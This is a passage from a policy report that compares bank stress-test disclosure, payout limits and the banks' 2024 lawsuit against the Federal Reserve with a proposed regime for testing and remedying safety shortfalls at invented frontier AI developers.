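Goldstein and Sapra use this and other theories to advise supervisors on disclosure. A supervisor concerned only with the stability of the whole system can publish totals, but one that wants to discipline individual banks has to publish named results. It should then make those results as precise as possible, describe each bank's exposures, and announce how a weak bank will fix its problem. They see a stronger case for disclosure in bad times than in good ones. But they also discuss a model by Bouvard and colleagues in which a supervisor that publishes only in bad times reveals that times are bad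 by publishing, and may therefore stay silent when disclosure would help most. Publishing every year on a fixed schedule avoids this problem, even if it does some harm in good years.

The Hirshleifer effect is a much weaker objection to publishing AI results. Frontier developers do not routinely insure one another the way banks do through overnight lending. The example also assumes that a bank is weak because of bad luck it can do nothing about, so insuring it is a pure gain. A developer with slow incident response can hire more people, and it has a reason to do so if a poor result makes its liability insurance more expensive. A weakness that no developer can yet fix might be an exception, because publishing which company has it worst could leave that company's customers unable to buy insurance at any price.

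### What investors learned from bank tests

Economists usually measure the information in a test result from share prices. They estimate how much a bank's shares would have moved with the market around the announcement, subtract that from the actual movement, and call the remainder an abnormal return.

In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) measured how share prices reacted to the 2009 test results at the 18 tested firms with publicly traded shares. Nine of these firms had shortfalls. Over the three days around the release in May, their average abnormal return was 12.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for the other nine. News of the shortfalls seems to have raised share prices, probably because the total of $75 billion was smaller than the $100 billion to $200 billion that analysts had expected.

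The same banks had gained even more over three days in late February, when the Treasury published the terms of its capital offer and Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks. Their abnormal return was 24.6 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for the banks without shortfalls. Investors had therefore guessed which banks were weak two months before the regulators named them.

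Investors had not guessed how weak these banks were. Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's February gain as a measure of the shortfall that investors expected. Among banks with similar expected shortfalls, those with larger actual shortfalls had lower returns in May, and the difference was statistically significant. Without adjusting for expected shortfalls, the size of the actual shortfall explained almost none of the variation in returns. So the finding depends on a single indirect measure and 18 observations. The study also calculated normal returns from 2006 and 2007 data, before the crisis. By 2009 weak banks' shares probably reacted more strongly to market news, which would exaggerate their abnormal returns.

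Later studies had to account for good news about one bank and bad news about another cancelling out in an average. Flannery and colleagues therefore measured the size of each share price movement, regardless of direction, on nine dates between 2009 and 2015 when the Federal Reserve published results. The average abnormal movement over three days was 2.75 percent. It was larger than normal on all nine dates, and significantly so on seven. Trading volume followed a similar pattern. The price of insurance against a bank's default moved significantly only in 2009.

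Shares of large banks that had not taken the test also moved, by an average of 2.38 percent. Tested banks' shares moved only 0.37 percentage points more, which suggests that investors learned at least as much about the industry as about the named firms. Flannery and colleagues support this reading by showing that untested banks' shares moved more if they usually rose and fell with those of tested banks.

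Flannery and colleagues also looked for the harms that Goldstein and Sapra describe. If official results made private research pointless, fewer analysts would follow the tested banks, but the banks in the original test gained about four more analysts each than other large banks did. Earnings forecasts did not get less accurate. The Hirshleifer effect would lead tested banks to lend to and borrow from other banks less, but they did not significantly reduce this activity. They also did not noticeably shift towards types of loan that did well in the official model, though the data could not show changes within a type. The years after 2009 were mostly calm, and the researchers acknowledge that the results might differ in a crisis. Two of the three worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as did all three researchers behind the 2009 study, so the evidence comes largely from within the Federal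 Reserve, which runs the tests.

Giovanni Petrella and Andrea Resti studied Europe's 2011 test and found that investors had not anticipated the results and reacted to them. Share prices responded to how badly each bank did in the scenario and to the new data on what the banks held. *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* combines five European and seven American tests from 2010 to 2018 and finds that banks that passed gained an average of 0.5 percent. Other studies have found smaller effects, and Heitz and Wheeler, in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures*, describe the overall findings as mixed.

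A price movement shows that investors changed their minds, but not that they were right to or that anyone became safer. The 2011 European test evidently moved prices, but Dexia passed it comfortably less than three months before its rescue. Shares may also rise because a good result lets a bank pay larger dividends, which leaves it with less capital. If prices don't move, the test may still have been useful, since a bank that expects publication may strengthen itself beforehand.

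### Who would act on an AI result

A bank's short-term lenders can withdraw their money the next morning, and they lose it if they wait too long. Nobody can put that kind of pressure on a frontier AI developer.

Business customers are the closest equivalent to the investors who act on a bank's published results. Many can switch to another company's model within weeks, and a hospital that relies on a developer's model would want to know that the developer might have to switch it off. But customers care mainly about harm to themselves, and a business that uses a model to write invoices loses nothing if someone else uses the same model to attack a water company.

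Insurers have more reason to care about harm to third parties, because they pay when a court holds an insured developer liable for it. They could set a premium more easily from a result such as "60 hours to contain" than from a statement that safeguards are adequate. But if courts rarely hold developers liable, or policies exclude catastrophes, even a terrible result will barely affect the premium.

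Investors will have more influence as frontier developers list their shares, but they too will respond mostly to the expected cost of fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Where founders keep voting control, unhappy shareholders can do little except sell. At least the supervisor would lose little information from the market by publishing results. Goldstein and Sapra worry that official results discourage traders from doing research that supervisors could learn from. They see no such problem where traders have no special knowledge, and few traders can test an AI model's safeguards.

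Governments buy AI systems and could refuse to buy from a developer that failed its test. Countries without their own testers could use another country's published results. The reaction of a developer's staff may matter just as much, because specialists are scarce and some chose their employer for its safety record. They also know better than outsiders whether a bad result is fair.

Market discipline would therefore probably be weaker for AI developers than for banks. But publication would be less likely to cause the harm that bank supervisors fear most, which is that a bank fails because its depositors leave. C's model does not become more dangerous when customers switch to A.

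### Attackers, top scores and false comfort

The greatest danger in publishing AI results is that criminals can use them. If the results show that developer C takes four days to block misuse, criminals learn which model to attack and how long the attack can last. Learning that a bank is weak on commercial property, by contrast, doesn't enable anyone to make its borrowers default.

Some details help an attacker much more than others. An attacker can immediately use the exact wording that got around a safeguard. Knowing that one customer's copy went without the update for 62 hours helps somewhat less, and knowing only that C missed the limit helps less still. Attackers may already know that C's customers run the model on their own servers, because C advertises this. The supervisor should therefore consider what each figure adds to what an attacker could easily find out.

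Ranking developers creates a different problem. On a test of hacking ability, the highest score belongs to the most dangerous model, but some customers will see it as the best one, and its developer might advertise the result. On a test of safeguards, developers competing for first place may focus on their scores and neglect whatever the supervisor did not measure. Listing developers alphabetically, with each result shown against a fixed limit, would weaken both incentives, although journalists would still make their own rankings.

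A pass can also reassure people too much. Developer A's 24-hour result applies to one kind of misuse, one version of its model and one weekend. For banks, Goldstein and Sapra recommend publishing exposures next to the result. According to the summary of their advice in Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, this would let the market judge whether a bank had "cheated" to pass. The AI equivalent would be to publish the main facts from the developer's regular filing and list the risks the supervisor did not test. If A replaced the model a month later, the published result should be marked as out of date.

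Developers will also object that publication helps their competitors. Goldstein and Sapra give this objection little weight in banking, because rivals gain what one firm loses, so society as a whole may lose little or nothing. That reasoning would not hold if rivals could learn from a published result how to build a more dangerous model, but they could not learn that from the number of hours a developer took to contain misuse.

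### How much to publish, and when

A full table of each firm's results gives outsiders the most information. Evidence from the 2009 US bank stress tests supports publishing one, because investors already knew which banks were weak and learned mainly from the size of the capital shortfalls. They would have learned very little from a list of passes and failures.

Graded bands, such as "up to 24 hours late", give attackers less information and discourage people from reading meaning into a one-hour difference. They also hide large differences within a band and exaggerate small ones at its edge. If a band ended at 48 hours, a developer that took 47 hours would look much better than one that took 49. The slower developer would have a strong reason to argue about the two hours, and a developer that took 40 hours would have little reason to improve to 30.

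Delayed release is common in computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker first and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. The deadline is essential because a developer could otherwise keep its result secret for longer by delaying the fix. Delay is less suitable for a model whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot repair the downloaded copies, so warning the people at risk early matters more than giving the developer time.

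The supervisor could put the most dangerous details in a confidential annex for security officials and a few legislators. Some results on biological weapons would probably have to stay there permanently. But results could also end up there because they are embarrassing, especially to the government. An auditor with the necessary clearance could check each year that everything in the annex belongs there.

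These methods work better together. For the three invented developers, the supervisor could publish bands a week after the drill and the hours 90 days after it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published after one week** | | | |
| Weekly users | 300 million | 40 million | 5 million |
| Who runs the model | A | Mostly two cloud companies | 600 business customers |
| Detected within 24 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
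| Contained within 48 hours | Yes | Up to 24 hours late | More than 24 hours late |
| Next drill | Within a year | Within 90 days | Within 90 days |
| **Published after 90 days** | | | |
| Hours to contain, supervisor's estimate | 24 | 60 | 96 |
| Hours to contain, developer's own estimate | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Hours spent blocking misuse on every copy | 6 | 28 | 62 |

A note under the table would give the version of each model, the date of the drill, and the limits of the test, in which the supervisor tried only one kind of misuse, using harmless topics. The confidential annex would contain the method that got around the safeguards, the activity that each developer's monitors missed, and the name of the customer that took 62 hours.

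The public table should include the developers' own estimates so that outsiders can compare them with the results of an independent test. GAO's readers could not make that comparison for the banks in 2009. Publishing the estimates also exposes the supervisor to criticism. If B later contains a real attack in 40 hours, people will ask why the supervisor estimated 60.

C will reasonably object that even the first part of the table makes it a target, so the supervisor should give C's customers the week before publication to install any missing updates. But C's long delay came mainly from those customers, and they are unlikely to hurry unless someone tells them they are causing it.

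## What happens to a firm that falls short

Publishing developer C's result does not oblige it to close its 48-hour gap. Bank supervisors have never relied on publicity alone. In 2009 they ordered ten firms to raise capital, and since 2011 they have been able to limit a US bank's payments to shareholders after a poor result.

### Two objections in 2014

Under CCAR, each large bank sent the Federal Reserve a plan for its dividends and share repurchases. The Federal Reserve subtracted these payouts and its own estimate of the bank's losses from the bank's capital. In 2014 the bank's Tier 1 common ratio, the forerunner of CET1, had to stay at 5 percent or more for nine quarters. If the preliminary results showed that a bank would fail, it had one chance to reduce its planned payouts. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs did this in 2014 and passed.

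The Federal Reserve could also object if it distrusted the way a bank planned its capital. Tarullo traces this power to the discovery, during the 2009 test, that many of the largest banks needed days to work out how much a single trading partner owed them across the whole firm.

In March 2014 the Federal Reserve approved 25 of 30 plans. *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (Federal Reserve, 2014) gives the reasons for rejecting the other five. Zions, a regional bank based in Utah, failed because its ratio was projected to fall to 4.4 percent. Zions Bancorporation (2014) had projected 5.9 percent for itself in the same scenario, or 6.9 percent if it sold about $400 million of new shares as planned. Zions submitted a new plan, which the Federal Reserve (2014) accepted in July with a projected ratio of 5.1 percent.

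Citigroup's capital ratio would have stayed at 6.5 percent, well above the minimum. The Federal Reserve objected to its capital plan because Citigroup could not reliably project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and because its internal scenarios did not cover all its activities. Supervisors had pointed out some of these problems before. None of them alone would have justified an objection, but together they made the Federal Reserve doubt the whole plan.

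*Citi and four other banks stumble in Fed stress tests* (Gandel, 2014) reported that the five banks could not increase dividends or repurchases for a year. According to *Fed Rejects Capital Plans of Citi, Four Others* (Borak), they had up to 90 days to submit new plans. The Federal Reserve could have stopped all their payouts, but it let them continue at the existing level. The financial penalty was therefore mild, though a public rejection embarrassed a bank's managers and sometimes lowered its share price.

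Citigroup's case is probably closer to what an AI supervisor would often find, which is a developer with acceptable results but unreliable methods. But the Federal Reserve no longer makes this kind of objection. It began phasing out the practice in 2019, and Barr says the 2020 reform turned the review into a traditional supervisory examination. Such examinations are confidential, so the public might never hear of a similar failure today.

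### How the stress capital buffer works

Since 2020 the test result has fed into a formula:

Stress capital buffer = largest fall in the CET1 ratio under stress + four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

If the sum is below 2.5 percent, the buffer is 2.5 percent. A hypothetical bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $22 billion of CET1 capital has a CET1 ratio of 11 percent.

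| Step | Percent of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| CET1 ratio at the start | 11.0 |
| Lowest CET1 ratio under stress | 7.8 |
| Fall under stress | 3.2 |
| Four quarters of dividends ($1.6 billion) | 0.8 |
| Stress capital buffer (3.2 + 0.8) | 4.0 |
| Minimum CET1 ratio | 4.5 |
| Total requirement (4.0 + 4.5) | 8.5 |

The bank has 2.5 points, or $5 billion, more than it needs. If it were one of the few banks whose failure would threaten the global financial system, it would also have to meet a surcharge of at least 1 point.

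A bank whose ratio falls below its requirement faces limits on payouts that take effect without a Federal Reserve vote. The capital rules divide the buffer into four equal bands and allow smaller payouts in each lower band. In the next table, a hypothetical bank earns $1 billion a quarter and normally spends $400 million of that on dividends and $400 million on share repurchases.

| CET1 ratio (%) | Share of average quarterly profit it can pay out | Most it can pay in a quarter |
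|---|---|---|
| Above 8.5 | No limit | No limit |
| Above 7.5, up to 8.5 | 60% | $600 million |
| Above 6.5, up to 7.5 | 40% | $400 million |
| Above 5.5, up to 6.5 | 20% | $200 million |
| 5.5 or below | None | Nothing |

At 7 percent, the bank could pay its usual dividend but not repurchase any shares. At 6 percent, it would have to halve the dividend. (If the past year's undistributed profit is larger than the quarterly average, the rules use that instead, but here it is smaller, at $800 million.) A bank that has lost money over the year can pay nothing while it is below its requirement.

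The formula treats share repurchases more leniently than CCAR did. The bank in the example repurchases $1.6 billion of shares a year and pays the same amount in dividends. In 2014 the Federal Reserve would have counted two years of both, or $6.4 billion, which would have taken another 3.2 points off the bank's ratio. The ratio would have fallen from 11 percent to 4.6 percent, and the Federal Reserve would have objected. Today the repurchases do not count, and the bank passes easily. Tarullo notes that the surcharge offsets some of this leniency for the largest banks.

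For many banks, the test result no longer affects the capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists 33 banks, 14 of which, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, have the lowest possible buffer of 2.5 percent, the same as smaller, untested banks. Two of the 14 have not yet received a buffer based on a test, and the other 12 did well enough to get the minimum. At the other extreme, Deutsche Bank's main US company has a buffer of 11.5 percent and a total requirement of 16 percent.

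The 2026 test did not change any bank's buffer, because the Federal Reserve had frozen the buffers until 2027 while it considered comments on its models. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's two latest results, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

### Why supervisors may need a remedy before they look

A bank that holds back dividends rebuilds its capital slowly, and only if it is making a profit, which may not be enough in a crisis. Judge (2020), in *Stress Testing During Times of War*, argues that supervisors will test rigorously in a crisis only if they have another way to deal with bad news, such as the Treasury's offer of capital in 2009. A crisis test is useful if investors learn something new from it, but the supervisor cannot be sure beforehand that the news will be good, and bad news can start a run. A supervisor that cannot stop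 a run therefore has good reason to make the test easy, or not to test at all.

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) models how much a government discloses about banks in a crisis. Investors may stop lending to all banks because they cannot tell which are weak. If the government identifies the weak ones, lending to the others resumes, but depositors run on the weak banks unless the government guarantees their deposits. A government that can afford the guarantee therefore discloses more.

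A government that can afford a large bill may spend less on average. Suppose disclosure costs a government nothing nine times out of ten and €100 billion the tenth time, while secrecy combined with subsidised lending always costs €20 billion. Disclosure costs €10 billion on average, but a government that could not afford a €100 billion bill will choose secrecy and pay €20 billion.

Europe's record mostly fits the argument. European supervisors tested banks in 2009 without publishing the results, and in 2010 they published a test that ignored most of the risk from government bonds. Europe had no common fund to recapitalise banks at the time. By 2014 the euro area had a permanent rescue fund, and the European Central Bank had promised to buy the bonds of troubled governments that met certain conditions. That year the central bank reviewed banks' assets, and Faria-e-Castro and colleagues think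 the review was probably as rigorous as the American tests.

Ireland allows a closer comparison, because the same banks were tested twice. Its two largest banks passed the 2010 test before the country had any rescue money, and a harsher Irish test found their shortfalls only after the money was available. Japan followed a similar sequence. Judge writes that its government injected large amounts of capital into banks in 1998 but kept relying on the banks' own optimistic assessments until the early 2000s.

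Other things changed in these cases too. In 2014 the European Central Bank was about to take over supervision of the banks it reviewed, so it had its own reason to find their problems first. Ireland's rescuers had insisted on a stricter test. In December 2011 the European Banking Authority published a €115 billion shortfall ten months before the permanent fund opened, though a temporary fund could already lend to governments that needed to support their banks.

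The American record suggests that a bank can make up a shortfall without public money. Tarullo recalls that when the Federal Reserve debated whether to publish CCAR results by name, some staff feared a "soft run" on any bank that fell short and had no Treasury money behind it. Others replied that the bank could reduce its payouts to shareholders. They turned out to be right, although some banks' shares fell.

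The pandemic was a harder test of Judge's argument. In June 2020 the Federal Reserve examined how banks would fare under three possible paths of recovery and published only the combined results. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stress Testing During a Pandemic* (2020), Judge warned that this could make investors more uncertain, but accepted that the Federal Reserve had reason for caution because nobody had authority to recapitalise a weak bank. The analysis was also less rigorous than a full stress test, which is another reason to withhold individual results. In December 2020, after financial markets had recovered, the Federal Reserve ran a second test with pandemic scenarios and published every bank's result, although there was still no public backstop. Supervisors seem to need a remedy large enough for the worst result they expect, and in calm times a bank's own profits may be enough.

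### What an AI developer could do instead of raising capital

Capital is an unusually convenient remedy for a bank that falls short. The bank can raise it from many different investors, a dollar of it absorbs a loss on any kind of loan, and the supervisor can measure both the shortfall and the remedy in dollars. An AI developer has no comparable remedy. Better protection against theft, for example, does not make up for a model that helps people build biological weapons, so the supervisor would have to choose a remedy that fits the particular fault.

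Strengthening safeguards is the closest equivalent to raising capital. A developer could retrain its model to refuse dangerous requests more often, hire people to watch for misuse at night, or store the model's weights more securely. But a new safeguard may not work, so the supervisor would have to repeat the test before accepting that the developer had fixed the problem.

Restricting a model's release works more like a limit on dividends. The restriction takes effect at once and costs the developer revenue until the repair is finished. The supervisor can also adjust it to the size of the shortfall. The developer might have to stop accepting new customers, or offer the model's hacking abilities only to approved security companies. If the model is still unreleased, the supervisor can order a delay. This gives software companies time to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit, but it does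 not improve the developer's safeguards unless the order also requires a repair.

Outside examiners would suit a developer that failed as Citigroup did, because the supervisor doubted its methods. They could check whether the developer was making the changes it had promised, though they would not make the model safer themselves.

Of the possible equivalents to bank capital for AI developers, insurance looks the closest, because it is also money set aside for losses. But capital can keep a bank from failing, while an insurer pays only after an attack. Insurance would reduce risk mainly if insurers inspected developers and charged careless ones more. American nuclear plant operators share the cost of a very large accident through an industry-wide pool, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. An AI pool might have the same effect, but a developer that falls short should still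 have to fix the problem.

### Mehta's three measures

A supervisor also has to decide how strict the remedy should be. Mehta bases this on three measures, for models that developers use internally.

Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing used to train the model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach. The most autonomous model in the industry has an autonomy factor of 1, and the most widely used has a reach factor of 1. Weighted red-team hours count the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults, with less weight given to experts who work for the developer or have limited access. The robustness score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

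Mehta's worked case is Model X, an invented research agent that about 400 of a developer's staff use. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations, its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15:

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The autonomy and reach figures are uncertain, partly because the developer has not fully disclosed which tools the model can use. So Mehta uses the upper end of each range, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach, which gives 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls in that tier. The next step is to weight the testing hours.

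| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and scores 0.62, so it falls short on both. Mehta would limit its network access to an approved list and forbid new users and tools. The model would lose write access to the system that feeds code into the developer's products until an independent auditor had checked it. The developer would also have to arrange more independent testing.

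Counting uncertainty against the developer gives it a reason to disclose more. The Federal Reserve does something similar when it assigns high loss rates to banks that file poor data. But Mehta is wrong to blame Model X's tier on the undisclosed tools. If the developer disclosed every tool and autonomy proved to be exactly 0.70, the upper figure for reach would still give 5.25 × 10^25, above the threshold. To leave the strictest tier, the developer would have to resolve the uncertainty about reach.

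Mehta describes all the thresholds as illustrative and the access weights as placeholders. Nobody has shown that 1,000 hours of testing are enough, or that a score of 0.75 makes a model safe. The scheme has no formula for deriving the controls from the shortfalls, whereas a bank can calculate its payout limit to the dollar. Because autonomy is measured relative to the industry's leader, Model X's score would fall if a rival built a more autonomous model, even though Model X would be just as dangerous.

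### Six months, and models already in use

Model X's developer could make up the missing 412 weighted hours in about two weeks if five testers from the national institute worked 40 hours a week with full access. Raising the robustness score might take a month, or it might be impossible with present methods. Banks could meet the six-month deadline in 2009 partly because investors will usually supply capital if the price is low enough, but a developer cannot guarantee a research result by spending more money.

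Six months can also be too long. A bank that would fall short in a severe recession is in no immediate danger unless one comes, but a criminal can exploit a weak safeguard in an AI model right away. An AI supervisor should therefore restrict the model immediately and set a deadline based on how long the repair should take. If nobody knows how to repair the fault, the restrictions should remain until the model passes.

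AI has no equivalent of a central bank's emergency money, but a government could prepare for some of the consequences of a bad result. It could require hospitals and other essential users to have a second supplier, and pay for the spare computing capacity that supplier would need to take them on. It could also keep a team of engineers ready to help a developer contain misuse. These preparations could not recover stolen weights or undo a deadly attack, but they would make a supervisor less afraid to order a shutdown, which is the main thing Judge wants from a backstop.

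When a model that millions of people already use has a fault, the remedy depends on who holds the copies. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours. If business customers run their own copies, the developer depends on them to install the fix. If anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot repair or withdraw the copies. The supervisor can then only warn likely victims, help them strengthen their defences, and restrict the developer's next model.

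By Judge's reasoning, a supervisor that can do nothing about faults in a downloadable model once it is released will be reluctant to look hard for them. Such models therefore need their most rigorous test before release, while the supervisor can still order a delay.

### The remedy for developer C

In the first drill, C spent 62 of its 96 hours getting an update onto every copy of its model. If its other steps take as long as before, it has to cut this one to 14 hours to meet the 48-hour limit.

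The supervisor immediately forbids C to sign up new customers that would run their own copies. C also has at most 90 days to switch its 600 existing customers to automatic updates, because the supervisor will hold another unannounced drill within that time. Any copy that has not checked for an update in the past 12 hours must refuse requests about computer security until it checks.

Suppose 540 customers agree and 60 refuse because they want to test every update themselves. C cannot ignore the 60, because C has not contained the misuse if even one copy is unprotected. C offers to run the model for them on its own servers, and ends its contract with any customer that rejects that offer too.

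The supervisor has published the consequences of the second drill in advance, so that C cannot bargain over them afterwards.

| Second result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 48 hours or less | C can sign up new customers again |
| Up to 24 hours late | The ban continues, with another drill within 90 days |
| More than 24 hours late | C must move every customer to its own servers within 30 days |

Developer B, which was 12 hours late, has the same 90 days to agree with its two cloud companies on a way to block misuse in 16 hours instead of 28. The ban does not apply to it now, but will if it is late again.

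In the second drill, C detects the misuse after 20 hours, prepares an update in 8 and installs it everywhere in 16. The total is 44 hours, so the supervisor lifts the ban. If C had again taken 96 hours, its customers would have had to move, and any hospitals among them would have used their second supplier until the move was complete.

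## How banks contested the tests

Developer C has so far accepted the ban on new customers, but a real company with that much revenue at stake might sue. US banks complained about the Federal Reserve's annual test for more than a decade before their trade associations sued over it in December 2024. By then Congress and the Federal Reserve had relaxed the test several times, mostly in ways the banks had asked for.

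### From complaints to a binding result

The main early complaint was secrecy. Under CCAR, the Federal Reserve could reject a bank's capital plan because of a model the bank could not see. It could also reject a plan because it distrusted the bank's planning, for which it had no published pass mark. In 2016 GAO found that the Federal Reserve had not disclosed enough for outsiders to understand how it judged that planning. The same year the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group with many members from the financial industry, argued that the tests were unlawful because the Federal Reserve had never invited public comment on its models and scenarios. The banks' lawyers made much the same argument in 2024.

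The Federal Reserve first gave up its power to object to a bank's planning. Banks could always call such judgements subjective, and the Federal Reserve had no number to cite in response. In early 2017 it exempted 21 of the smaller and simpler firms from these objections. It made its last such objection in June 2018, to Deutsche Bank's main US company. It broadly ended the practice in 2019, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025).

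Congress eased the testing rules for smaller banks in May 2018, in a law that passed with votes from both parties. It raised the asset threshold for automatic annual tests from $50 billion to $250 billion. Banks with less than $100 billion were exempted, and those with between $100 billion and $250 billion needed only periodic tests. The Federal Reserve tested 35 firms in 2018 and 18 in 2019. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked a Senate committee in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that the bank's business was low-risk. The bank failed in 2023, before its first supervisory test.

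The banks got much less disclosure than they wanted. Under its 2019 policies, the Federal Reserve published some equations and sample results but kept the full models secret, because banks might use them to improve their results without reducing their risks. The Clearing House, a bank trade group that later became part of the Bank Policy Institute, had called this "untenable", arguing that a bank that adjusts to a published rule is obeying it rather than gaming it.

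That reply works less well for a stress test than for a speed limit. Driving slower is exactly what the authorities want, whereas a bank supervisor wants the bank to be safer and can measure safety only imperfectly. The Clearing House responded that any gap between measured and actual risk is a fault in the model, which publication would help to fix. But a bank that profits from the gap has no reason to report it.

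In 2020 the Federal Reserve made the test result part of each bank's capital requirement. Tarullo had suggested this change in a 2016 speech, while he still led bank supervision. Banks again asked for public comment on the scenarios and models. The Federal Reserve answered that some volatility was inherent in risk-based capital requirements, and that its methods were "not part of the proposal". The plaintiffs later cited both answers in the lawsuit as evidence that the Federal Reserve had not taken the comments seriously.

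### What the associations asked the court to do

The Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024), filed on 24 December, has five plaintiffs: the institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Ohio Bankers League. No bank sued in its own name, perhaps because banks deal with the Federal Reserve every week and need its approval for many things. The two Ohio groups have their offices in Columbus, so the plaintiffs could file there instead of in Washington.

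The suit relied mostly on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules. Before adopting a binding rule, an agency must normally publish a draft, consider the public's comments and respond to the significant ones, a process called notice and comment. The table groups the complaint's seven counts by what they challenged.

| What the associations challenged | Why they considered it unlawful |
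|---|---|
| Scenarios for 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No notice and comment |
| Models for the same years | No notice and comment, no publication, and no fair warning to banks, which the Constitution requires |
| Three policy documents of 2019 | No adequate reasons for rejecting comments |
| The 2020 rule that created the buffer | No adequate reasons for rejecting comments |

Banks argued that the Federal Reserve should have treated its stress test models as rules because the models have the force of law. A model determines a bank's projected losses, those losses determine its buffer, and a bank that falls below its buffer faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses.

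The associations had a useful precedent in *McLouth Steel* (1988), a case about a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency used to predict whether chemicals in a steel company's waste would contaminate groundwater. A federal appeals court held that the agency had treated the model as binding and should have invited comments on it. In Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment* (2025), filed the following March, the associations argued that their case was stronger because the environmental model had not directly imposed obligations on anyone.

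The Federal Reserve ran the same model on every large bank, which makes the model look a lot like a general rule. That weakens one reply the Fed could have made, that each result was a decision about one bank and the model was only a way of establishing the facts for it. The Fed had a better defence of the scenarios, because it published them every year and had taken comments on the framework for designing them.

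The associations did not oppose stress tests, and said they supported the buffer. They wanted the court to require notice and comment from the 2026 test onwards, and said they would leave the buffers of October 2024 and the 2025 test in place. In the March motion they went somewhat further, asking the judge to set aside the 2024 results and the rules of 2019 and 2020, and to forbid enforcement of the buffer after October 2026 unless the models and scenarios had been through notice and comment.

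### The Federal Reserve concedes before a ruling

The Federal Reserve had started making concessions on 23 December 2024, the day before the suit, while Barr was still vice chair for supervision. It announced that it would soon seek comment on changes to make the test more transparent and the buffers less volatile, according to NTD's *Banking Industry Groups File Lawsuit Over Federal Reserve Bank 'Stress Test' Policies*. The Fed cited changes in administrative law as a reason. Six months earlier, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

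The associations sued anyway because their time to challenge the 2019 documents would run out in February 2025. The head of the American Bankers Association said the suit preserved their legal options "if the Fed falls short", according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*. The associations also argued that the Federal Reserve's announcement helped their case. Under the regional appeals court's precedents, they said, an agency's recognition that a policy should go through notice and comment supports the claim that the policy is a binding rule. An agency that offers to consult may therefore weaken its own defence.

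The associations asked for a ruling by 31 October 2025, in time for the next test, American Banker's *Banks move for speedy end to Fed stress test lawsuit* reported. They did not get one. In April the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in May the judge paused the case at both sides' joint request. The associations thought their resources were better spent on the coming rules than on litigation, according to Banking Dive. The pause was to last until 1 August, and National Mortgage News' *Stress-test suit pause lets all sides fight another day* noted that neither side gave up any legal options. On 31 July the court extended the pause, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court grants extension of pause in stress test lawsuit* (2025).

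The main proposals followed on 24 October 2025. According to KPMG, they covered disclosure, the models, scenario design and the data that banks must file, with comments due by 22 January 2026. The Federal Reserve also published draft scenarios for 2026 and gave the public until 1 December to comment. In SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency*, several industry associations welcomed the openness but objected that the Federal Reserve would keep "inordinate discretion" and would not have to explain its choices from year to year.

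In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the existing buffers until 2027, so that year's test had no effect on capital requirements. No judge had ordered the freeze. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.8 to 11.2 percent. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest decline since the 2020 reform.

Under the final rules, issued on 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve will seek comment every year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. It will start averaging results over two years in 2028, because the public will by then have had a chance to comment on the models used in both years. 鲍 reports that on the same day the Federal Reserve issued the rules, it opened a 60-day consultation on a better model of banks' non-interest income, such as fees.

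The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*, a record of the case whose latest entry is from May 2025, lists the suit as pending. On 5 December 2026, 中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, said the associations were satisfied that the Federal Reserve now discloses its models' equations, variables and coefficients before the test, and had decided to withdraw the suit. The banks got most of what they wanted, but if the case ends this way, no court will have decided whether the secret models were lawful.

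### Volatility, and what averaging does to it

The associations' figures on volatility come from the industry's own economists. They estimated that changes to the test in 2022 raised the combined buffer by 0.4 percentage points, and by 0.6 points at the banks that matter most to the global financial system, even though the banks' portfolios had not become riskier. By another industry estimate, the changes added $55 billion to the capital that three of the largest banks needed. In 2024 three banks' buffers rose by more than 2 points.

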